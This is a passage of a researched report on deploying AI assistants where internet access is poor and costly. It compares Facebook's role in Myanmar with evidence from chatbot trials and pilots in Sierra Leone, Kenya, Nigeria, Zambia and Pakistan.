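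Facebook paid for BSR's assessment, but BSR kept editorial control. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called the assessment "anodyne" and disputed the press's impression that it was an admission of guilt. Amnesty International later went further than BSR and concluded that the volume of anti-Rohingya content had created a significant risk of real violence. Facebook's parent company, Meta, has since faced similar accusations in lawsuits in Kenya over the war in Ethiopia.

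### Free data, cheap phones and the army

About 10 million people in Myanmar were already using Facebook in June 2016, the month before Free Basics arrived, so roughly half of the 20 million users of early 2018 had joined without it. The other half joined while cheap phones, competing networks and several free Facebook offers were all available, and user totals don't separate their effects. Loper's results from Africa make it likely that Free Basics added some users, but it seems much less likely that Facebook would have stayed small in Myanmar without it.

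Free data may have had more effect on what people did after they joined. Someone on the free text version could read a rumour at no cost but had to pay to open a news site and check it. But the free version was a limited channel for propaganda, because it left out photographs and videos.

The violence of 2012 is hard to explain by starting with Facebook, because fewer than 2 in 100 people were online even in 2013. The UN mission cited reports that posts about the rape and murder of a Buddhist woman had added to the tension in 2012, but most people who heard the story must have heard it offline. BSR described the country before 2013 as "a rumor-filled society at every level". Cheap internet let rumours spread faster and later reach many more people.

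By 2017 the army was running its own campaign. Facebook found that seemingly independent news and opinion pages were secretly pushing the army's messages. In August 2018 it removed 52 pages and 18 accounts, some of which openly belonged to the army. Together they had almost 12 million followers. UN investigators later reviewed 10,000 posts from 43 pages, made in the second half of 2017. According to Human Rights Myanmar, the investigators concluded in 2024 that coordinated hate campaigns had been part of a broader strategy to dehumanise the Rohingya before and during the crackdown.

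The army would probably still have attacked villages in Rakhine if Facebook had closed in Myanmar in July 2017. It had its own chain of command, and the UN mission traced its methods to a counterinsurgency policy from the 1960s. Facebook could have had more influence on civilians. The mission found that militias, local officials, monks and other civilians took part in abuses or helped with them, and a hate campaign on Facebook could have drawn in more of these people or discouraged others from objecting. The threats against human rights defenders are easier to connect to Facebook because they appeared under Facebook posts.

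### Studies of phones, the internet and violence

Studies of related questions in other countries disagree. Pierskalla and Hollenbach compared maps of mobile coverage in Africa with the locations of organised violence and found that coverage substantially increased the probability of conflict. They argued that phones help armed groups coordinate. Democratic Audit's *The spread of communications technology may facilitate increases in levels of anti-government* (2016) describes a similar pattern for the internet. When the share of people online was 11.2% rather than the average of 4.5%, the expected number of violent events was 18.9% higher. However, countries with more internet users differ in many other ways, and statistical controls may not capture all of them.

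In Iraq, by contrast, Shapiro and Weidmann found in a 2015 study that insurgent violence fell when mobile coverage expanded. A plausible reason is that phones let civilians inform on insurgents and let the security forces listen in. The effect of a phone network may therefore depend on which side gets more use out of it.

Some study designs come closer to showing cause and effect. *Liberation Technology*, in Microeconomic Insights, describes a study that used lightning, which damages phone masts and so slows the spread of coverage for reasons unrelated to politics. Phones increased protest in Africa, but only during economic downturns. When growth fell by one standard deviation (a typical-sized swing), protests per person rose by 8 to 23% more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none. Protest differs from violence, but here too the effect of phones depended on local conditions.

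A study of Russia is more relevant to hatred of a minority. Bursztyn and colleagues (2019) found that the spread of VK, a Russian social network similar to Facebook, led to more ethnic hate crimes, but only in cities where nationalist feeling was already strong. Myanmar before Facebook resembled those cities. The study is probably the best statistical evidence that a social network can make existing hostility more violent.

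None of these results applies directly to Myanmar in 2017. The African and Iraqi studies are mostly about rebels or protesters organising against a state, while the main perpetrator in Myanmar was the state's army. The Russian study counted crimes by individuals and small groups. Loper compared places that got Free Basics earlier and later, which could isolate the effect of free Facebook, but used the comparison to study the election of women to parliament.

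### A public feed and a private answer

A bundled assistant could repeat the way Facebook arrived in Myanmar, with a fast commercial launch and few staff who know the language, but it would deliver information differently. Facebook's main page is a feed of posts that software ranks for each user. Posts that draw more reactions tend to reach more people, and angry posts often draw many. It is uncertain how much this ranking spread hatred in Myanmar. Human Rights Myanmar tried to measure the effect but gave up after months, mainly because the platforms share too little data with outsiders.

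An assistant's reply goes to one person, who can't share it with one tap, so a false claim spreads less easily. The reply also lacks the endorsement of someone the reader knows. PRIO's *Segregation Kills*, which argues that social media fuels violence in African states, notes that social media links mostly connect friends and acquaintances.

But people can still pass an answer on. BSR found that most people in Myanmar shared a post by copying its text into a new one instead of using the share button. An assistant's answer could spread the same way, and the next reader wouldn't know a machine had written it. Rumours can also spread without a ranked feed, as the chain messages of September 2017 did when they crossed the country in private chats.

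Private answers are also much harder for outsiders to investigate. The evidence about Myanmar exists largely because the posts were public. The UN mission could count how often users had shared a threat and search for copies months later. Facebook also kept data from the pages it removed and began giving it to UN investigators by 2020. With an assistant, the company may hold the conversations, but journalists and local rights groups can't see them. They can ask the assistant test questions, but the answer may change with the wording, the language or the next update, so a test may miss what users saw.

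An assistant can also repeat an error on a large scale. If 10 million people have the same assistant and 1% of them ask about a disputed massacre in one week, one model will give 100,000 answers. If that model was trained mostly on an army's version of events, many of those answers will favor the army, whereas a Facebook user might at least have come across an opposing post. The army would not need a network of fake pages for this if its statements made up much of what was written on the subject in the local language. Errors are easier to fix in one respect, because the company can correct the model for everyone at once instead of finding 16 copies of a post.

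An error can be corrected only after somebody notices it. In September 2017, local groups found both versions of the chain messages and alerted Facebook. If two neighbours asked an assistant about the same attack in different languages and got different answers, they would find out only by comparing their phones.

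## WhatsApp chatbots for teachers in Sierra Leone and business owners in Kenya

Outsiders can study a chatbot's private answers if the organisation that runs it shares its records. Björkegren and colleagues got such records for theTeacher.AI, the WhatsApp chatbot for Sierra Leonean teachers. They analysed 40,350 queries that 469 teachers sent over 17 months, and compared a sample of the answers with what Google would have found. This is probably the best study of how people use an assistant where the web is expensive and most of its content is foreign.

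The Sierra Leone study did not test whether the chatbot left anyone better off. The best evidence on that comes from randomised trials, in which researchers decide by lottery who gets the assistant. The first large trial in Africa gave a similar chatbot to business owners in Kenya, and the weaker businesses lost money.

### What the teachers did with it

Teachers in Sierra Leone have few resources. Primary schools have 42 pupils per teacher, and 19% of the teachers surveyed in the study had a bachelor's degree. In 2020, 34% of secondary schools had electricity and 8% had internet access. For primary schools, the figures were 6% and 1%.

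In 69% of conversations, the teachers wanted a fact or an explanation, such as the history of basketball. Another 11% were about planning lessons or setting tests. People elsewhere would look up most of these things with a search engine.

The median teacher used the chatbot on about one day a month and sent three queries, while the busiest tenth used it on about five days or more and sent at least 21. About 70% of teachers were active in their first month, but only about 25% were active by month 17, and the later figure covers only the earliest group. The sample excludes teachers who never returned to the chatbot after the training day. Among the 529 teachers with known training dates, about 60 never returned, and including them would lower the first-month share to roughly 62%.

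Even so, more teachers used the chatbot regularly than web search. In a survey of one group of teachers, 25% said they searched the web for help with teaching at least monthly, including 3% who did so daily, while 53% used the chatbot at least one day in every 30 on average. The chatbot figure comes from its logs and the search figures from teachers' memories, so they aren't quite comparable, but the gap is large. And 40% of the teachers said they had lent their phone to colleagues who wanted to ask the chatbot something, so more people used it than the logs show.

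The survey also asked where teachers went for information about teaching. About 77% named the chatbot, 69% books and 37% the internet, and the difference between the chatbot and books was not statistically significant. So most of these teachers already had books to check the chatbot's answers against, though they started using it before they regularly used the web.

When asked why they sometimes chose the chatbot over search, 85% of the teachers said it gave a useful answer right away and 72% said it was more trustworthy. Those who found it more trustworthy may have checked its answers and found them reliable, or they may have trusted it only because its replies were direct and well written.

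The teachers received between one and several hours of training and a brochure on how to write a good question, because some teachers in the pilots had struggled to get useful answers. In a later test of the same chatbot, GPE KIX, an international education research programme, gave groups of teachers different amounts of support. Those who had coaching used the chatbot most, and for the widest range of tasks. A customer who gets an assistant with a mobile plan may receive only a text message with a link.

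### The cost of a web page and of an answer

For the comparison with Google, the researchers searched for a random eighth of the questions that opened a conversation. They used an IP address in Freetown and a browser set up to imitate a cheap phone.

Sierra Leonean sites supplied 2% of the results, and three quarters of those came from the education ministry. Most of the ministry's results were PDFs laid out for printing. One teacher asked how to teach fractions to 11-year-olds in Sierra Leone, and Google found the ministry's lesson plans for that class, a file of 50,000 words and 2.2 megabytes. The chatbot replied in 123 words with general suggestions, such as sharing a cake equally among friends. The ministry's file was much closer to what the teacher was supposed to teach, but few people would download and read it on a phone.

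The average web page used 2,499 kilobytes of data, and the average chatbot answer used 0.80 kilobytes. At Sierra Leone's price of $1.01 per gigabyte (1,048,576 kilobytes), the data for a thousand web pages costs $2.41, and the data for a thousand answers costs less than a tenth of a cent.

Almost all of the cost of an answer is for computing. OpenAI charges for each token (a word or part of a word) that goes into or comes out of the model. The chatbot sent its standing instructions twice with every question to make them harder for users to override. These instructions made up about two thirds of the cost at 2024 prices.

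| | Data used | Data cost per thousand | Data and AI computing per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 2,499 KB | $2.41 | $2.41 |
| Chatbot answer, GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2023 | 0.80 KB | Under $0.001 | $2.38 |
| Chatbot answer, GPT-4o mini, 2024 | 0.80 KB | Under $0.001 | $0.30 |

This is the basis for the study's finding that AI was 87% cheaper than web search. The result depends heavily on the date. A year earlier the two cost almost the same, and at September 2022 prices a thousand answers would have cost about $31. At 2024 prices, all 40,350 answers would have cost about $12, or about $25 if the chatbot had sent as much of the earlier conversation as it could with each question.

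The 87% figure also combines costs that different people pay. The teachers paid for data, and the chatbot's operators paid for the computing. A teacher's own saving was therefore close to 100%, but it lasts only as long as somebody else keeps paying OpenAI. Similarly, the figure for the web leaves out what publishers spend to run their sites.

The researchers probably underestimated how much data searching uses. They left out the list of results and counted only one page per question, although people often open several. When they loaded 16 of the pages in an ordinary browser, the pages used about five times as much data as their main method had measured, partly because advertisements kept loading.

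However, much of the saving comes from removing pictures, advertisements and code, which does not require AI. The main text of the average search result was 3,311 words, or around 20 kilobytes. Loading a thousand such pages as plain text would cost about two cents, much less than a thousand chatbot answers. The chatbot's advantage over plain text is that a teacher can read an average reply of 156 words instead of searching 3,311 words for the right paragraph.

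### How accurate the answers were

To compare quality, the researchers recruited 25 teachers from around the world through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each teacher saw ten questions, each paired with either the chatbot's answer or the text of one of the top five search results. The teachers did not know where the responses came from. They could look things up but were asked not to consult a chatbot.

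They thought 10% of the chatbot's answers contained inaccurate information, compared with 31% of the search results. On a five-point scale, they rated the chatbot's answers 1.2 points higher for relevance and 1.1 points higher for helpfulness.

The difference in accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Some raters marked a page as inaccurate because it did not answer the question. For example, a question about the word "effect" produced a page about "affect", which may have contained no false statements. Each rater also saw a single page picked at random from the top five, whereas a person searching can skip the bad ones. In ratings by a language model, 46% of individual results contained most of the core ideas in the chatbot's answer, but for 74% of questions at least one of the five did. A person who chose well would therefore have done much better than the random draw.

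The sample is also small. The researchers discarded four raters' answers to the question about inaccuracies because its wording was confusing. That left about 70 ratings of search results, so the 31% amounts to about 22 judgements.

Nearly all the raters probably lived outside Sierra Leone, so they could also have missed errors in the chatbot's answers. To protect confidentiality, the researchers had removed three questions that named people, places or organisations in the country, although a model is most likely to make mistakes on questions about local facts. The researchers confirmed at least three false answers among the 100 in the test. In one, the chatbot claimed that English has no two-letter words and then listed some.

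Other conditions favoured the chatbot. It worked only in English, which models handle best, and refused questions that were not about education. But its answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old. The newer model whose price was used to calculate the 87% saving answered all three of the failed questions correctly.

Two of the six authors had developed the chatbot and owned shares in the company behind it. The Columbia University researchers who did the analysis declared no such interest. The study did not measure whether the teachers' lessons improved or their pupils learned more.

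### Business advice in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, did measure results, in a trial with 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses. They recruited the owners through Facebook advertisements in 2023 and surveyed them three times before the trial, so that they knew how each business was doing. Then they randomly gave about half of them free use of a WhatsApp chatbot that ran on GPT-4. (Meta has since put limits on which chatbots can run in WhatsApp.)

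The other owners received business guides from the International Labour Organization. Earlier studies had found that people rarely read such guides, so the guides served as a kind of placebo. Both groups were offered help and regularly reminded to use it, which makes it less likely that one group reported better results just to please the researchers.

The chatbot's instructions included information about Kenyan businesses. If an owner asked how to raise money, it would suggest relatives or a *chama*, an informal savings group, whereas plain GPT-4 might have recommended venture capital. Each reply contained three to five suggestions, and the owner could type a number to learn more about one. Of the 322 owners who had access, 275 used the chatbot at least once.

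The researchers then surveyed everyone four times over about two months and combined profits and revenue into one index. On average, the chatbot made no detectable difference to this index. The main estimate was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 0.06 to a gain of 0.16, so a large average benefit is unlikely.

The average combines two opposite results. Before the trial, the researchers had planned to compare owners whose businesses were above and below the median. According to the final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the weaker businesses did nearly 10% worse with the chatbot than without it, and the stronger ones may have done over 15% better. The evidence for the loss is firmer, because in the 2024 draft the range for the weaker businesses excluded zero, while the range for the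 stronger ones just included it.

Total income can rise even when half the owners lose money. If one owner earns $200 a month and gains 15%, while another earns $40 and loses 10%, their combined income rises by $26 a month, but the poorer owner is $4 worse off. A programme that reported only its total or average effect would count this as a success.

### Why the weaker businesses lost

Otis and colleagues found no sign that struggling owners asked worse questions, which would have been the obvious explanation. Struggling and stronger owners both sent a median of about nine messages, on similar topics. A statistical model trained to predict from an owner's messages whether the business was strong or weak did no better than chance, and neither did one trained on the chatbot's replies.

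Weaker and stronger owners followed different suggestions. Among weaker owners without the chatbot, 39% mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their business, and the share was about 12 percentage points higher among those with it. Stronger owners more often described changes that suited their own business. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes an internet café owner who started renting out gaming accessories and a car wash that began selling cold sodas to waiting customers.

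The researchers conclude that the stronger owners had better judgement about which advice to use. This explanation is plausible, but they developed it after seeing the results, and the evidence for it is mainly word counts from the owners' own descriptions. Another possible explanation is that a failed advertisement does more harm to a business with little cash, even if it was sensible to try. Discounts and advertising also cost money immediately and may bring in customers later, so two months could have been too short to see the benefit.

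Whichever explanation is right, the losses do not seem to have come from false statements. "Lower your prices" is neither true nor false, and it is good advice for some shops. It would probably have passed an accuracy test like the one in Sierra Leone. Checking a second source wouldn't have helped much, because many business guides give the same advice. The owner needed to know whether it suited their own shop and street, and the chatbot had only what the owner had typed to work from.

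These owners were also not especially short of information. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had run the business for a year, and all of them had joined the study through Facebook. But 80% had never used a generative AI tool, so most resemble the customers of a free bundle in that respect. People with less schooling might do worse, or they might be more cautious and ignore more of the advice.

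David Holtz, one of the researchers, is optimistic about a better version. He told Columbia Business School that the chatbot costs only a few dollars per person once built, and that some evidence suggests human coaches can help people use AI advice. The MIT Sloan article suggests that a chatbot could ask for more detail about a business before giving advice, and warn owners about tactics that reduce their margins. The Kenyan trial tested none of these changes.

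### Trials in schools

Results from schools are better. The World Bank ran a trial in nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024 (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*). Students worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free assistant that ran on GPT-4, in up to twelve 90-minute sessions after school. Teachers gave them an opening prompt for each topic and walked around to keep them on task.

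The students who won places scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the final test than those who didn't. Part of that test was about AI and computers, which the other students had no reason to study. The gain in English, the main subject, was 0.24. They also scored 0.21 higher on the school's ordinary English exam, which covered far more than the programme had. These are large effects for six weeks, since the median education trial in poorer countries raises test scores by about 0.10.

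But the trial can't show how much of the gain came from Copilot and how much from extra time with a teacher. The winners had up to 18 extra hours of supervised English, while the other students got no after-school sessions.

Many students also missed the final test. Only 64% of those who had won a place took it, and 50% of those who had not. If the missing students in the second group were mainly the stronger ones, the gain would look too large. The effect stayed positive when De Simone and colleagues tried to adjust for this. It fell by half, to 0.16, when they left out one girls' school that supplied a third of the sample. San Martin and Sajid (2025), who check research for the World Bank, reproduced every table and chart from the original data. That rules out calculation errors but doesn't make the two groups more comparable.

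De Simone and colleagues also predict that a full school year with perfect attendance would raise scores by 2.2 standard deviations, which would be extraordinary for any kind of teaching. The prediction assumes that week 36 would help as much as week 6.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone. For eight weeks in late 2025, half of the classes used Gemini in about half of their lessons, and the rest had ordinary lessons. Both groups spent the same hours on mathematics, so extra time could not explain a difference in their results. Teachers in both groups had the same training, and an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests without knowing which students had used Gemini.

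The Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The uncertainty range is 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Google, which makes Gemini, helped run the trial but registered its analysis plan beforehand. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials, lists 1,423 students with results from both the first and last tests.

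The students used a feature called Guided Learning, which leads them through a problem instead of solving it. About three quarters of Gemini's messages contained a guiding question, and only 2% gave a direct solution. Teachers set the goals for each lesson, wrote the opening questions and led a discussion afterwards. Google and Fab AI say the teachers mattered as much as the software.

This makes it hard to apply the results to a free assistant on a phone. Cassava's partners are to offer the same Gemini app without data charges, but a student alone at home can switch the guidance off and ask for the answers. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, point out that many trials test specially adapted systems and so reveal less about the chatbots students normally use. They had 211 students at an American college study a new topic with either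 ordinary AI tools or none. Students with AI did better, even on a test without it a week later, but the gains faded for those who had the AI write their essays. An earlier trial in Türkiye, which De Simone and colleagues cite, found that students could learn less if they used an assistant as a crutch.

### Who gains most

In all three African trials, people who were already doing well gained more. The Nigerian students with better grades and richer families improved most. In Port Loko, the effect rose by about 0.20 for each additional standard deviation of starting score. If the relationship is linear, a student one standard deviation above the average would have gained about 0.45, and a student one below about 0.06. Among the teachers in Sierra Leone, those with a degree used the chatbot more than twice as much as the rest, though there were too few of them to be sure of the difference.

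Studies of office work in rich countries have mostly found the reverse. When customer service staff or professional writers got an AI tool, the weakest improved the most. Otis and colleagues think the type of task explains the difference. A worker can often send an AI-written email as it is, but a business owner has to choose among two dozen suggestions.

That can't be the whole explanation, because school exercises are also narrow tasks with right answers, and the stronger students still gained more from them. Basic skills probably matter too. De Simone and colleagues heard that, for many of the poorer students, the sessions were among their first experiences with a computer. Google and Fab AI suspect that weak reading, unfamiliar technology and low motivation held some students back. All three are probably more common among people who get a free assistant before they get the rest of the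 web.

The trials also differ in how the weaker half of participants fared. The Nigerian students gained at every level of ability, and the weaker students in Port Loko seem at worst to have gained little, but the weaker Kenyan owners did worse with the assistant. The Kenyan owners were also the only participants who used it without a teacher in the room and who risked their own money on its answers. Three trials are too few to tell which of these differences mattered.

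The evidence that an assistant improves access to information is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it improves people's lives. The Sierra Leonean teachers got cheap, readable answers they would seldom have searched for, and most were accurate enough for schoolwork in English. So far, whether such answers benefited people has depended on who asked, what they did next and whether somebody was there to help.

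### Farming trials that have not finished

Farming may be the most important test, since a farmer who follows bad advice can lose a season's income. According to the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?*, a chatbot from the non-profit Digital Green has already reached 460,000 farmers and farm advisers in five countries. Another, Virtual Agronomist, has reportedly raised profits by a factor of up to 4.7. That figure does not come from a randomised trial, and farmers who sign up for such a service and follow its advice may differ from their neighbours in other ways, such as having the money for fertiliser.

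Better evidence is coming from two trials. The AEA RCT Registry's *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* describes a trial of Digital Green's chatbot in 600 Kenyan villages. The trial will run until March 2027 and measure productivity and income as well as knowledge. The registry's *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* describes a similar trial in 317 villages in the Oromia region.

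Some newer trials also address the limits of the Sierra Leonean study. In northern Nigeria, maize farmers can get advice in their local language, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*. All the farmers in that study can use the tool, so the results may show more about how to present advice than about whether the tool makes farmers better off. A trial with self-employed people in Tanzania uses voice-based training, which could suit people who read with difficulty. The AEA RCT Registry's *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (2026) lists that trial as running until the end of 2026.

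J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a Kenyan study in which a WhatsApp chatbot answers farmers' questions and helps them coordinate with local agents who provide farm services. If the farmers do well, it may be partly because they can also ask an agent who has seen their fields.

The Ethiopian trial continues until the end of 2027. By then, the first free periods that Econet, Airtel, Jio and Vodafone offered will all have ended.

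## A telephone line that answers questions in Zambia

In Zambia, people whose basic phones can't run a WhatsApp chatbot or a data-free Gemini app can call an assistant and listen to its answers. Customers of the mobile operator MTN dial 667 to reach an information line that belongs to Viamo, a Canadian social enterprise. They get ten free calls a month, and MTN charges a small amount for each call after that. The line opened in 2015 with recorded messages on subjects such as health and farming. In May 2023 Viamo added an assistant, Ask Viamo Anything, which uses OpenAI's ChatGPT.

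The fullest account of the service is *Voice-First Generative AI for Impact* (Deshpande, 2025), a case study for GSMA. GSMA has given Viamo grants, and Viamo supplied the study's usage data and worked closely on it. Viamo has since described the study as independent research.

Only about half of Zambia's mobile connections in 2024 were on smartphones, and more than 10% of the population lived outside mobile broadband coverage. Even so, the assistant's users already had other sources of information. Most had already been calling 667 for its recordings, and some compared the assistant to an online search engine, so they were presumably familiar with search engines.

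### One question, step by step

Deshpande gives the example of a farmer who wants to know how to protect maize from pests. The farmer dials 667, chooses English and picks the assistant from a menu. A recording explains what the assistant does and gives sample questions. Viamo added the samples because its first users often left "empty" questions, even though they knew the line well.

Viamo's system then records the farmer's question, and speech recognition software turns it into text. A filter discards questions that seem harmful or too sensitive. The others go to ChatGPT with instructions to keep the answer short, practical and easy to understand, and a synthetic voice reads out the reply. Callers waited three seconds on average. They asked follow-up questions after about 35% of first questions.

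A speech recognition mistake affects every later step. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five such services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, one of them on a Viamo phone line. When a Hindi speaker pronounced "mushroom" as "mushraum", the software wrote down a similar-sounding word, which a translation program turned into "mosquitoes", so the reply was irrelevant. Translation programs also turned some spellings of the Hindi word for paddy rice into "money".

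The Zambian line works only in English, so it needs no translation, but the software still has to recognize local accents and local names for pests. A farmer who asks about mushrooms and gets an answer about mosquitoes will notice the mistake. A misheard number is more dangerous because the answer may still sound sensible and callers never see the transcript.

Even when the software transcribes the question correctly, ChatGPT can get the answer wrong, for example by recommending a pesticide for the wrong insect. Correct answers may also be hard to understand or act on. In a survey of more than 800 farmers who used the services in Kenya and Bihar, a third said the information was not easy to understand. Farmers with less schooling were more likely to say so, and the survey probably understates the problem, because 30% of respondents had some higher education. Half of those who had not acted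 on the advice said they lacked the money or couldn't get the supplies.

In Zambia, 95% of questions received a response. Viamo's *Speaking volumes* reports that 97.2% of questions related to the United Nations' development goals were understood and answered. Neither figure measures whether the answers were accurate.

### Who called and what they asked

Between May 2023 and January 2025, about 36,000 people asked the assistant roughly 614,000 questions, or 17 each. Deshpande suggests that the assistant is especially valuable to women, who asked more questions than men and were more likely to follow up. But women made up 59% of the assistant's users, compared with 66% of all callers to the 667 line since it opened. All of these figures are approximate, because callers gave their own age and sex when they first used the line and several people may share one phone.

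Most users were young, with 37% under 18 and another 41% between 18 and 24, but these percentages come from only 344 users. The figures on subjects come from 730 questions, about one in every 840. Of these, 23% were about health, 21% about education and 7% about agriculture.

If the 730 questions were a random sample, they would be enough to estimate the main subjects' shares. The true share for health would then probably be between 20% and 26%. But Deshpande doesn't explain how the questions were chosen, and a sample from one week of the school term could easily include too many homework questions. The sample is also too small for rarer subjects. About 3% of the questions, or around 22, concerned politics and government, which is too few to learn much about what callers ask before an election.

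Callers seem to have liked the assistant. Its users made an average of 25 calls in the 20 weeks after the launch, up from 5 in the 20 weeks before, and listened to 40 messages, up from 9. That was still only five or six calls a month, and the average user stayed within the free allowance.

However, Viamo began the pilot with 500 of its most active users in Zambia and opened the assistant to all callers only in November 2024. These frequent callers may have been unusually keen to try something new on the line. Viamo also sent them text messages about the assistant, which would have reminded them of the line itself. The pilot had no similar group without the assistant, so it can't show how much of the increase the assistant caused.

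Viamo states in its publicity that the assistant's users "engaged 4x more" than users of traditional automated phone services. The case study appears to have compared the same selected people before and after they got the assistant, although Viamo's wording suggests a comparison between two groups.

### From approved recordings to open answers

Before the assistant was added, callers could hear only material prepared in advance. Viamo wrote the messages with its clients, mostly aid agencies and charities, and translated them into local languages. Government agencies approved the recordings before callers could hear them. The news came from ZNBC, the state broadcaster.

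This made a dangerous mistake less likely, but it also let institutions decide what callers could learn. If no client had paid for a message about goats, a caller with a sick goat got no help. A government can also keep embarrassing information out of messages it has to approve. Viamo's chief executive has acknowledged that donors and organisations like Viamo limited people's choices, and argues that AI gives callers more control.

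Nobody approves the assistant's answers before callers hear them. Deshpande writes that Viamo "does not have full control over the quality of content" and that some answers may be unsafe, especially for younger users. This is a serious concern because more than a third of the sampled users were under 18.

Viamo's main safeguard during the pilot was the filter on questions, which rejects those about violence, hatred and discrimination, among other subjects. Viamo sets the rules together with its clients, so the organisations that used to choose the messages still influence what callers can hear about. But a filter on questions can't catch a wrong answer to a harmless question, such as how much paracetamol to give a child.

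The filter could also block people who need help. Gender-based violence was the subject of 24% of the most popular recorded messages. If a woman asks the assistant what to do about a violent husband, the filter has to distinguish her question from a request for help with hurting someone. Deshpande doesn't report how often it gets this right. Questions the filter rejected may be among the 5% that received no response, along with silent recordings and speech the software couldn't make out.

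Callers who chose a local language could hear only the approved recordings, while English speakers could also ask the assistant questions. English is Zambia's official language, but only about 2% of people speak it as their first language. Many more learn it at school, but people with little schooling, who have the most to gain from a service that requires no reading, are the least likely to speak it well.

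### Why callers trusted it

In interviews with GSMA, users described the assistant as trustworthy, clear and cheaper than looking for information online or in books. Some students played its answers aloud to classmates. Users also felt more comfortable asking the assistant than asking other people, whose answers varied. Relying on the assistant spares callers these conflicting answers, but they also miss disagreements that could warn them an answer may be wrong.

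People probably trusted the assistant partly because of the line it was on. The first users had been listening to recordings on 667 before the assistant was added, and they may have assumed that somebody checked its answers too.

Callers also valued being able to ask about taboo subjects. Many of the health questions were about sexuality and sexually transmitted infections. One caller asked about the symptoms of HIV, then what to do about them, then how to get tested and how soon treatment could start. Someone too embarrassed to ask a nurse or a relative could benefit a great deal from learning where to get a test, even if the assistant gets some details wrong.

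Privacy is especially important to people who share a phone. They told GSMA that they felt safe because nobody could link their number to a particular subject. This may be true within a household, but Viamo can know much more about a caller, possibly including that they asked about HIV. In Deshpande's diagram of a typical call, information from the call helps build a profile of the user for later calls. Viamo also earns money by giving clients data on its audiences' behaviour and preferences, although it could do this without identifying anyone.

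None of this shows whether callers were right to trust the answers. Viamo and GSMA do not appear to have published a test of the answers' accuracy, and Deshpande lists a comparison between callers with and without the assistant only as future work.

### Pilots since the Zambian one

Viamo planned to bring the assistant to 19 more countries in 2024. By March 2025, according to Deshpande, it had started pilots in five: Botswana, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ghana, Nigeria and Pakistan. It also offered more specialised assistants in several countries. In October 2025 MTN Rwanda presented Miss Baza, a voice assistant in local languages that uses Viamo's technology, as TechAfrica News reported. Viamo now wants to reach two billion people who lack a smartphone or internet access.

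There are far fewer published results than launches. The Congolese pilot, which is in French, appears to have none. In Pakistan, Viamo built an assistant called Noor that answers questions about floods and other disasters. GSMA's *Viamo Pakistan* describes a November 2024 grant for the service, whose content is based on the disaster authorities' teaching material. At its launch in May 2025, customers of the operator Ufone could dial 3321 and ask a question in Urdu.

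Almost a year later, officials presented Noor again at a ceremony in Islamabad, according to Aaj News' *Pakistan launches voice-based AI platform 'Noor' for disaster response* (2026). CW Pakistan's *UK Launches Noor, Pakistan’s First Voice-Based AI Platform For Disaster Response* (2026) also treated Noor as new, and gave no figures on how many people had called or how accurate the answers were. Noor has a language problem similar to the one in Zambia. Fewer than one in ten Pakistanis speak Urdu as their first language, and most people in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, the province whose disaster authority advised on the service, speak Pashto.

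A trial in Nigeria should produce better evidence. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025) describes a Viamo line that 100 community health workers in Kano and Oyo states can call while they see patients. The trial is to cover about 3,000 consultations. Medical experts read the transcripts within an hour. If they find an unsafe answer, one of them phones the health worker with a correction, and the team tries to reach the patient. PATH cites an earlier Nigerian study in which such workers had good results when they could phone a doctor, so it isn't enough for an assistant to be better than no help. The trial began recruiting patients in June 2025, but no results appear to have come out yet.

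The Zambian line received about 1,000 questions a day. If a reviewer needed two minutes for each, checking them all would take around 33 hours of work a day, or four to five people on eight-hour shifts. That seems affordable for one country, though health questions would need reviewers with medical training. Checking every question would be much harder for a service with two billion users.

Viamo can also limit the sources the assistant uses. Viamo's *HerAI* (2025) proposes a family planning line for Malawi in Chichewa, the country's most widely spoken language, that would answer only from material experts have reviewed. For each question, software would search this material for relevant passages and give them to the language model. Collis and colleagues recommend this method but warn that it doesn't guarantee safety, because the search can pick the wrong passage and the model can still make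 things up. Like the recordings, the assistant also couldn't help with subjects that nobody has prepared. In the survey of farmers in Kenya and Bihar, incomplete or irrelevant information was the main reason people gave for not recommending a service.

The general assistant has also changed since the pilot. Okeke (2025), in *Viamo launches offline AI assistant for basic phones*, describes it as combining a language model with selected material about each country. Viamo's *Voice AI at population scale* lists human review and referral to a person among its safeguards, which vary by service. Experts may therefore check a Viamo assistant closely in one country while a similar one elsewhere runs with little supervision.

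Operators are also trying voice assistants from other companies. MTN Zambia introduced a second one, Call Natasha, in February 2025, according to ITWeb's *MTN Zambia deploys customer service AI assistant* (2025). The service covers topics from financial tips to international news. Arab News' *Pakistan telecom operator launches AI-powered agriculture bot to promote smart farming* (2026) describes a similar service from Telenor, which gives farmers market prices and advice in Urdu.

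### Answers by text message

Text messages avoid misheard speech, and users can reread an answer or show it to someone who knows the subject. But users have to be able to read and type, and a single message holds only 160 characters.

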